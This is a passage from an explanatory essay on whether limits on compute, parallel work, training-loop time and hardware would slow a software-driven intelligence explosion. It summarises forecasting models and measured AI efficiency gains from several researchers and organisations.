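More efficient software seems to avoid the need for more hardware, since both experiments and AI researchers would take less compute to run. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that can train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments at that scale.

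In the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, however, better algorithms do not increase the number of useful experiments. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of compute for experiments and its largest training run takes 100, so it can run ten full-size experiments. An algorithm that is twice as efficient would let it reproduce its old model with 50 units, and so run 20 experiments at that level. But the developer will also use the better algorithm in its next 100-unit training run, which will produce a more capable model. An experiment at the new level takes 100 units, so the developer can still run only ten.

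If researchers can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, the developer can run 10,000 instead of ten. Whitfill and Wu show that a one-time gain like this, though huge, doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change those conditions, the AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn how to improve next year's model from experiments on models only as capable as last year's. If they can, better algorithms reduce the compute that research needs, and the loop can continue. Better algorithms don't reduce it if only experiments close to the latest model are informative. Chan and colleagues consider this question unresolved.

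### Can researchers manage with less compute?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that if a shortage of frontier experiments held back algorithmic progress, that progress should already have slowed. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close to frontier size. Yet algorithms did not improve more slowly, which is good evidence against a σ near zero. A growing workforce may have made up for the missing experiments, but that would be a case of labour replacing compute. The evidence is weaker if the companies responsible for most of the progress could still run as many large experiments as before.

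There is also direct evidence that small experiments can be informative. According to Forethought, OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known design will behave at a larger scale is easier than finding out whether a new design will still work at that scale.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that training algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Small tests would therefore understate many improvements. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. In that case, if compute stopped growing, AI capabilities would stop improving too, however good the algorithms became.

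They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the difference. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept scaling up and had little reason to look for other kinds. With a fixed amount of compute, AI researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university researchers already do.

Other kinds of research, such as work on the tools and instructions around a finished model, need little compute. AI researchers could also check experiments for mistakes before running them and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear. Forethought argues that only one of these routes has to work. However, a route may run out of improvements after a few months, so a lasting explosion would need one with a lot of room for progress.

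Sceptics often borrow values of σ from other industries. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. Forethought gives a range for economic estimates that corresponds to σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap the acceleration at between 2-fold and 100-fold. Forethought doubts that these values apply to AI research because most come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers rather than smarter ones.

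Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, partly because it finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible. This guess is a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers, and it is sensitive to the weights in the formula. At σ = 0.83, the ceiling is 32-fold if compute and labour have equal weight, but less than eightfold if compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed.

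After accounting for a possible shortage of compute, Forethought gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. This is a very demanding definition of an explosion, and smaller accelerations could well happen even if it isn't met.

### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026, METR tested how much AI systems gain from a larger research budget. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 of human contributors' work. Cunningham and colleagues report that the AI systems found their first improvements cheaply, but that their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

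The budget covered both the AI systems and the chips for their experiments, so a shortage of experiments probably didn't hold them back. They seem to have run out of improvements they could find. More hardware would do little for researchers in that position, though more capable AI might do better. The published curve for the AI systems also comes from a single run on a model far smaller than commercial ones.

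OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used to run coding models is harder to interpret. If AI labour can replace experiments, a company should shift compute towards AI researchers as they improve. But it would also make this shift if its AI had only just become useful for research and the share had started close to zero.

A direct test of how research progress depends on labour and compute would give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making this cheaper by using AIs as the researchers. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If twice the staff would achieve little without twice the compute, the two are complements.

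In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors list shortages of experiments, training compute and inference compute among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming.

### What a hardware overhang would add

If compute and labour are complements, spare hardware can accelerate progress only temporarily. Suppose an overhang gives a developer ten times as much compute for both AI researchers and experiments, which at first makes research progress ten times as fast. Suppose also that each doubling of software quality makes the next one twice as hard, so β is 1. Once software is ten times as good, its growth rate has fallen back to what it was before the overhang was used. If software had been tripling every year, this tenfold improvement would take about ten months instead of two years. Progress would then keep slowing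 unless the developer obtained more chips.

To keep a steady growth rate in this example, the developer would have to double its hardware each time its software quality doubled. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's stock grew as fast, its software could also improve about 3.3-fold a year. That would be very rapid, but it would not be an explosion unless hardware growth accelerated.

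If compute and labour are substitutes, the loop doesn't need an overhang to keep going. Spare hardware shortens the early doublings if r is above 1, but gives only a temporary burst of progress if r is below 1.

Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a model that leaves out experiments. The amount of hardware affects how fast research goes, but whether an explosion occurs depends on how quickly capability and efficiency improve. He tried 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and 49% produced an explosion, though he warns against treating this figure as a probability.

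If σ is slightly below 1, as Forethought suspects, an explosion could begin on existing hardware and need more hardware later. At σ = 0.83, 100 times as many researchers would increase research effort sixfold, compared with tenfold at σ = 1. With 100,000 times as many, the increase would be only 20-fold, compared with more than 300-fold. A large stock of spare chips would delay the point at which a shortage of experiments limits progress, and that point would be hard to foresee from the early acceleration.

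## Do faster AI researchers count for more than more numerous ones?

A million AI researchers who think at human pace do as much thinking in a year as a thousand who think a thousand times as fast: a million years' worth. If the work is a million separate tasks that each take a day at human pace, both groups finish in a day, because each fast researcher does a thousand tasks one after another.

The groups differ when each step depends on the last. A problem with 50 sequential steps, each requiring a month of thought, takes the slow group more than four years, and most of its members have nothing to do. One fast researcher needs about a day and a half. Fast researchers can also do the parallel work of a larger slow group by taking tasks in turn, but adding slow researchers does not shorten work that must be done in sequence.

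If each step also ends with an experiment that lasts a week, both groups spend 50 weeks waiting. The slow group then takes just over five years and the fast group just under one, so thinking a thousand times as fast makes the research only about five times as fast. How much a speed explosion could add to an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the shares of AI research spent on sequential thought and on waiting.

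### Why adding researchers stops helping

Most growth models of an intelligence explosion focus on the number of researchers, and Tadepalli compares gains in running efficiency to population growth. In the standard growth equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a billion, so there is no limit to how fast progress could be with enough researchers.

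The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times. Duplicating research doesn't help either, because a second copy of a paper about the same algorithm is worth almost nothing, whereas a second copy of a factory doubles the output of goods.

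Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual model, meaning whatever helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. The effective amount of research is then the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current tools can put to use. If the tools can keep only 50,000 AI researchers usefully busy, 20 million will achieve no more than 50,000 would.

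What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition still applies, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

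We can learn little about the ceiling from past data. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using them all. The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Even OpenAI, whose staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, had months to find useful work for each group of new hires. Estimates of r from such periods may not hold when millions of AI researchers start work at once. A historical r below 1 would still be evidence against an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

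Nobody has measured the ceiling. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. The same test could compare a thousand agents with a hundred that run ten times as fast.

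Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that human science gains more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. Discoveries build on earlier ones, so nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. The number of scientists rose enormously during the twentieth century, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and problems getting harder could explain part of it. Yudkowsky mainly blames the bureaucracy of human science, which AI researchers need not share, so extra AI researchers may help more than extra human scientists have.

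*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes the stricter view that extra agents contribute nothing to new insights, because these come one after another. Many agents can share only routine work, such as tuning a model's settings. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could still fit a year of such insights into a few days. The claim about extra agents seems too strong. When researchers don't know which of a thousand approaches will work, a thousand agents can try them all at once, even if each attempt is a long chain of thought.

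Making AI researchers think faster avoids much of the coordination problem that comes with adding more of them, because one researcher who does ten times as much work has nobody new to coordinate with. Faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments, though. More chips let a developer run more experiments at the same time, but Trammell points out that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten the sequence of calculations within each one.

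### Why the length of a loop matters more than the gain

The standard equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if every small discovery immediately made all AI researchers better. But someone has to build the improved system before it can help develop the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. Such short steps hardly matter, but a step in AI research can last months or years.

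Suppose an AI's capability, A, starts at 1 and each six-month loop adds A² to it. If the same growth happened continuously, A would reach infinity after exactly six months. With separate loops, A is only 2 at that point. It then rises to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after three years, about 10 trillion, which is still finite. No rule that adds a finite amount per loop can make A infinite by a given date, because only a finite number of six-month loops fit in before then. The same is true if the loops get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

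Ord turns this into a theorem. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the generation times of successive loops, growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so infinitely many loops fit into a finite time.
2. The gains from the loops add up without limit.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the first loop takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, and the nth 12/n. The total time is then infinite, so growth cannot be singular even if every loop multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. If the nth loop instead takes 12/n^1.01 months, the total time is finite, and a gain of just 1/n per loop is enough for singular growth.

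However, singular growth is not always more alarming. In the example with 12/n^1.01, A takes about 100 years to reach infinity. In the example with 12/n, A never reaches infinity, but more than 12,000 loops fit into the first ten years.

Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows how much generation time matters in a feedback loop. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The level rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 immediate ones, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

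This makes it hard to recognise singular growth from recent progress. Ord shows that if AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would outgrow every exponential without becoming infinite at any date. Yet someone watching those months might think it was heading for infinity. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage in which models learn from problems with checkable answers.

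### An explosion that reaches a minimum loop time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. The table shows how much the minimum generation time matters over 36 months. Each loop improves the AI by 50%, and the first takes six months. In every row but the first, each loop is 20% shorter than the one before until it reaches the minimum.

| Generation time | Loops completed in 36 months | Total improvement |
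|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | 6 | 11-fold |
| Falls to a minimum of 3 months | 10 | 58-fold |
| Falls to a minimum of 1 month | 19 | about 2,200-fold |
| Falls to a minimum of a quarter of a month | 43 | about 37 million-fold |
| No minimum | Infinitely many by month 30 | No limit |

If each loop takes at least one month, the first nine loops take 26 months and improve the AI about 38-fold. The last ten take one month each and improve it another 58-fold. From month 26, growth is exponential at a constant 50% a month, far faster than the original 50% every six months.

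The example optimistically assumes that AI researchers still find a 50% improvement when the loop shrinks from six months to one. To do that in a sixth of the time, they have to think faster, work in greater numbers or be better at research, even as new ideas get harder to find.

Ord expects a real explosion to go through similar phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as the AI approaches some limit. This might be a limit of its design, training data or hardware, reached well before any limit on intelligence itself.

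Growth can be dangerous without leading to a singularity. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### How much does retraining slow the loop?

Some loops in AI research already take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites its own scaffold (the instructions and tools around the model). But Ord expects these improvements to run out unless the model itself changes, and training a new leading model takes about three months.

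Tom Davidson estimates the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His rough median estimate is that software has to double in quality five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can halve training time with one more doubling of training efficiency if they use it to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The loop then needs six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

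Retraining would slow the fastest explosions most. In Chan and colleagues' example, software has to double about 2.6 times before progress becomes twice as fast, so one extra doubling to make up for retraining would make the acceleration take about 40% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, the extra one would make the acceleration take twice as long.

Davidson's calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as AI took over more of the research. He also built a simple model in which full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. The table shows how many months pass before the software in the model becomes infinitely good.

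| Doublings of software before progress is twice as fast | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the initial run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Some of this delay probably arises because the version with retraining uses half of its compute for training, while the version without it uses all of its compute for research.

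Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or AI finds large improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a model. He calls the work a rough note and is not very confident in its methods.

Training cannot become arbitrarily short, because a model learns through a long series of updates, each starting from the result of the last. Suppose a 100-day run consists of a million updates of just under nine seconds each. To finish in a day, the developer would have to complete each update in under a tenth of a second or find a method that needs far fewer of them. Extra chips can process more data in each update, but beyond some point this barely reduces the number of updates needed. The chips also have to exchange results at every update, which takes time. Faster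 chips, quicker connections and algorithms that learn from less data would all help. A speed explosion in hardware might supply the first two.

### Experiments that thought cannot hurry

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a broader objection in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. The title is his word for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. Learning how cells age requires experiments on living cells, and a faster mind doesn't speed up their metabolism. Physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the process it models, but scientists still have to check it against the real process, which runs no faster than before.

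Kelly's examples apply more to what a very capable AI could do after an intelligence explosion than to the explosion itself. An AI that studies AI doesn't need living cells, because it experiments on programs. His objection still applies to training runs, and to abilities that AI can learn only from events in the world. For example, an AI may have to wait months to find out whether each of its business plans succeeds.

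A lack of data could also limit progress once AI surpasses the people whose work it learned from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists. It predicts that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, partly because models can already exceed human performance by learning from trial and error.

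Yudkowsky proposes judging what limits a field by whether its instruments sit idle. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests they are short of thinking time rather than instrument time. Astronomers and particle physicists, however, schedule every minute on their instruments. By this test, AI research looks more like astronomy, since AI companies run their chips day and night. The test isn't conclusive, because the owner of an expensive machine has good reason to run it at night even when good ideas are scarce.

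Yudkowsky also doubts that slow instruments would hold back a fast AI for long. He compares such an AI to a high-speed civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection. Its members would analyse all the existing data and put most of their effort into getting faster instruments. People have had less reason to build them, because their own thinking was usually the slower part. But he concedes that building equipment takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm, so this delay could still prevent a very sudden explosion.

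By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster hardware to be a key factor in an intelligence explosion, although his 1996 essay had centered on it. Because serial speeds had stalled and new chip factories were slow to build, he thought an AI would sooner improve its algorithms or spread to more existing machines. He still expected those changes to make its thinking much faster, though perhaps only once, because the first human-designed AI would probably perform many unnecessary steps in sequence. On this view, a speed explosion would contribute to an intelligence explosion mainly through software, at least early on.

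### What would a company of fast researchers achieve?

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) try to estimate the value of faster researchers by imagining slower ones. They compare three AI companies that each use as much compute in total as 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Working time | Quality of staff |
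|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody better than today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | Like a leading AI company's |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He argues that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help at least as much, and his best guess is a 20-fold acceleration. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do far worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to do only slightly better, has to explain why returns to better labour should drop just above the present human level.

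Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than humans. If they assumed that faster researchers would add little, human AI companies would prove them wrong.

One reason for a difference is that companies choose methods that suit the staff and compute they have. Similarly, a farm that loses 99% of its water will grow far less wheat, but 100 times as much water won't produce 100 times as much wheat. Greenblatt replies that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so there is nothing special about the present balance of staff and compute. This reply is weaker if the scarce resource is experiments close to the size of the largest models, because their number has not grown in the same way.

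The comparison also leaves out the minimum loop time. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore any difference in how long the companies' training runs can last, and to assume that each company can spread a run over enough chips. The thought experiment therefore supports a large benefit from faster, better and more numerous researchers, but it can't show whether training runs would slow their progress.

It changes speed, numbers and quality at once, but Greenblatt's allowance for crowding lets us roughly separate the effect of numbers from that of the other two. He assumes that going from 4,000 to 200,000 people multiplies progress by about 50^0.3, or 3.2. If the effects multiply, the remaining factor of about six in the 20-fold acceleration comes from staff being 50 times as fast and also better. Speed and quality together would then increase progress by about twice the factor that the 50-fold increase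 in numbers does.

Making AI researchers faster also costs more than adding more of them. Anthropic's fast mode offered up to 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. If the price reflects the hardware used, a developer that ran all its AI researchers at this speed could run only a sixth as many. With the same exponent of 0.3, the smaller number alone would cut progress to 58% of its former rate. If 2.5 times the speed made research 2.5 times as fast, progress would still be 46% faster overall. But if a 50-fold increase in speed makes progress only six times as fast, a 2.5-fold increase makes it about 1.5 times as fast, and research would be about 10% slower overall. A developer with millions of AI researchers would therefore gain from speed at that price only if thinking, rather than running experiments, took up most of their time.

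## How could smarter AI create spare hardware and faster machines?

If AI can make its own software more efficient, a developer can get more AI researchers, or faster ones, without making or buying more chips. Suppose a developer's chips run 1 million AI researchers, and a new version of the software needs only a tenth of the compute for each. The same chips can then run 10 million. Or the developer can keep 1 million and free nine-tenths of its chips, which creates a new hardware overhang. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can put improved AI systems back to work on research almost immediately.

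Running efficiency can improve repeatedly, so an intelligence explosion could keep creating spare capacity, whereas a single late breakthrough would create it only once. In the standard growth equation, doubling software quality doubles the number of AI researchers, so adding an overhang separately would count the extra researchers twice.

The equation leaves out hardware that was being used for something else. If serving customers takes a tenth as many chips as before, the developer can move the rest to research. Efficiency can also let the model's capabilities run on machines that were previously too small. A model that takes up 200 gigabytes won't fit on a home graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but an equally good model a tenth of the size will. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best freely downloadable models that fit on a home graphics card trailed the most advanced models by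 a year or less on several measures. If that pattern held for AIs that can do research, home computers could run equally capable ones about a year after the first appeared.

### Three ways to use a tenfold gain

Suppose a developer has 800,000 chips and runs each copy of its model on eight of them. As in the earlier example, the chips spend 3.75 milliseconds per token reading from memory and one millisecond exchanging data with each other, so each copy produces about 210 tokens a second. AI then finds a way to do equally good work while reading a tenth as much data. The table shows what the developer could do with the gain.

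| Use of the gain | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Relative size of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the gain) | 100,000 | 210 | 1 |
| More copies, on one chip each | 800,000 | 330 | 1 |
| Faster copies, on eight chips each | 100,000 | 730 | 1 |
| A larger model, on eight chips per copy | 100,000 | 210 | 10 |

A single chip can now read the whole model in three milliseconds and doesn't need to exchange results with other chips. The developer can therefore run eight times as many copies, each almost 60% faster than before. If the developer keeps using eight chips for each copy, the copies become only about three and a half times as fast as before, because exchanging results still takes a millisecond.

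The developer has to train the larger model before running it, and running models more efficiently frees up only a small part of the compute this training needs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, so a model ten times as large would need about 100 times as much compute to train. Running models took about 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Cutting that to a tenth would raise its compute for training and experiments by about 70%, enough for a model about 30% larger. More efficient running can thus multiply the number of AI researchers without making them much smarter, unless training becomes more efficient too.

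Letting each copy think for longer can also turn the gain into better work, without new training. Ten times as much thinking is equivalent to 8 to 16 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Cunningham and colleagues' conversion between capability and running compute, on tasks where more thinking helps. Sixteen points is the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. But the work then takes longer to finish, unless the copies can divide it up.

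Developers have so far used much of the computing capacity freed by more efficient software for larger models and longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given test score fell quickly, but the cost of running a whole test on the latest models at the time stayed level or rose.

Higher spending is not the only reason AI has become more capable, however. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling about as fast even among models that met strict cost limits. Among tasks of a given length, AI may succeed mainly on the cheaper ones, which would make the limits look easier to meet than they are.

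### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

Epoch AI based its estimate of a 13-fold fall in cost each year on test results. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They counted both the price of each token and the number of tokens each model used, since a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter.

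The most striking example is a test of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for four hundredths of a cent. This 725-fold fall is far from typical. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months.

Earlier studies also found very rapid falls, but their figures vary with the method. According to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues estimated that token prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of a whole test, which fell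 only 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025.

Prices can fall because chips get cheaper or because companies accept smaller profits, and neither lets an existing chip do more work. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. They looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition between the companies that host them should keep profit margins low, and then divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs. This left an improvement of about threefold a year from software.

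For a fixed stock of chips, the threefold yearly gain from software is a better guide than the 13-fold yearly fall in prices. Threefold a year is about 10% more capacity each month, so a developer could run ten times as many copies after a little over two years, and 100 times as many after a little over four. Chan and colleagues write that the present pace of efficiency improvements would expand a fully automated research workforce 100-fold "over months or years". At the rate prices have fallen, that would take 22 months. If AI made software progress ten times as fast, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a month.

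The first AIs that can do research might get cheaper unusually quickly because they would be new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. One explanation they suggest is that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra. A developer that runs its own model doesn't pay that premium, so the developer would free no chips when the premium disappeared. But the prices of downloadable models have also fallen faster at high scores than at low ones, which suggests that part of the early fall comes from better technology.

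Test scores probably overstate the savings for real work. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports Epoch AI's warning that developers may train models specifically for the tests, and that a good score doesn't necessarily mean a model can do useful work. A small model that matches a large one on science questions may be a much worse researcher.

Some of the savings also take time to arrive, because a smaller replacement model frees chips only after the developer has finished training it. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model called Terra that matched the earlier GPT-5.5 on tests at half the price. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) attributes the new models' efficiency to changes in both the models and the software that runs them. A developer can install new software on its chips straight away, without waiting for a training run.

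### What has AI done for its own software?

AI has already made some of these improvements. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) wrote a program for assigning computing jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. With a million chips, that would be like adding 7,000. AlphaEvolve also made one calculation in Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the calculation must have taken up only about 5% of that time. Because AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, this is a very small case of AI speeding up the training of its successors.

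AI agents have since beaten specialists at a harder task. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* describes agents that rewrite kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. On one Nvidia B200 chip, a model with 1 billion parameters generated 2,118 tokens a second using the agents' kernels, against 1,649 using kernels that engineers had written by hand, a gain of 28%. Together AI sells this service and measured the gain itself, and the model is tiny by 2026 standards.

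Larger gains tend to come from software that nobody had optimised yet. Somov (2026) reports in *Auto-Optim* that the coding agent Claude Code made part of a video-generating model three times as fast on a single chip, from 14.5 seconds to 4.8. More than half of the saving came from standard steps the starting version lacked. The agent then got stuck at 6.6 seconds, adjusting settings to little effect, until the engineers added a rule telling it to try structural changes. It needed 18 experiments to match a result that had taken people 105.

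The agent stopped when the chip was busy 99.8% of the time, almost entirely with calculations the model required. Better programming can't save much beyond that point, so further savings have to come from a model that needs fewer calculations. Forethought guesses that training could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reaches physical limits, but the guess doesn't cover the efficiency of running models.

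Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers and Claude made the claude.ai website and desktop app about three times as fast in two weeks. Claude found the delays and wrote the fixes, and the engineers approved every change. This is good evidence of how quickly AI can now improve a large program, but the changes sped up the app, not the model behind it or the AI chips it runs on.

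The documented gains from AI on well-optimised software range from about 1% to 30%, far below the tenfold gain in the example. Ten successive gains of 26% would multiply to tenfold, but gains may overlap, which would make the total smaller. When Gundlach and other colleagues combined several improvements to language model training, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. The evidence so far suggests that AI would free up capacity steadily rather than create a sudden tenfold surplus.

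### Faster thinking on the same chips

Some efficiency gains, such as serving more users each time a chip reads the model, allow more copies to run without making any of them faster. To raise serial speed, software has to reduce the work or waiting time needed to produce each token. Together AI's kernels did this, making a single model 28% faster.

Engineers at the internet company Cloudflare achieved a larger gain without new chips. A language model first processes the user's text, which mostly requires arithmetic, and then writes its answer, which mostly requires reading from memory. When one machine does both jobs, the jobs delay each other. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, in *超大規模言語モデルを動かすための基盤構築*, describe giving the two jobs to separate machines. The time per token, measured near the slow end of the range, fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30, on the same number of chips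 and while serving more requests.

People designed that change, but AI agents increasingly do this kind of engineering. If AI made a similar threefold gain at the start of Yudkowsky's idealised speed explosion, it would cut the four years by more than half. Smarter AI could also design faster chips, but factories would have to make them first. An intelligence explosion would therefore contribute to a speed explosion sooner through software than through new chips.

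Developers already compete on speed because an agent's delays add up over many steps, according to Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse*. In May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it advertised as four times as fast as comparable models. The model also beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of agents, so a newer model can be both faster and more capable. Longer reasoning slows answers, so a model that produces tokens twice as fast but needs four times as many takes twice as long to answer.

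### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives strong reasons to doubt that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If they did, a breakthrough could make old or small computers suddenly powerful. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

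The transformer accounts for most of the difference. Compared with its predecessor, the LSTM, it needed about an eighth of the compute to reach modest accuracy and a twenty-ninth to reach higher accuracy. The advantage grows to about 350-fold when extrapolated to the size of 2023 training runs. Developers also learned to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, which matters more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold for runs of the 2023 size, with 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, depending on these two advances.

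The large-scale figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, so they could be far off. The small-scale result was measured directly, and it matters more for old hardware. For very small training runs, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the roughly 32-fold gain from better chips. Someone trying to train a capable AI on an old computer would then have gained less from that decade of research than from buying a new computer.

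Algorithms can also seem to improve when they don't, because the gains from some of them depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM. This apparent progress would stop if the developer stopped adding compute.

These results concern training. A developer can train a model on a huge cluster and then run it on much smaller machines, so dependence on scale is a stronger argument against training advanced AI on old hardware than against running it there. Dependence on scale may still indirectly limit how efficiently models can run, since developers often improve small models by training them on the output of large ones. The study also stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Another study equates the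 improvement from that change to a tenfold increase in training compute, but the models also need more compute to run.

### When would faster machines leave hardware spare?

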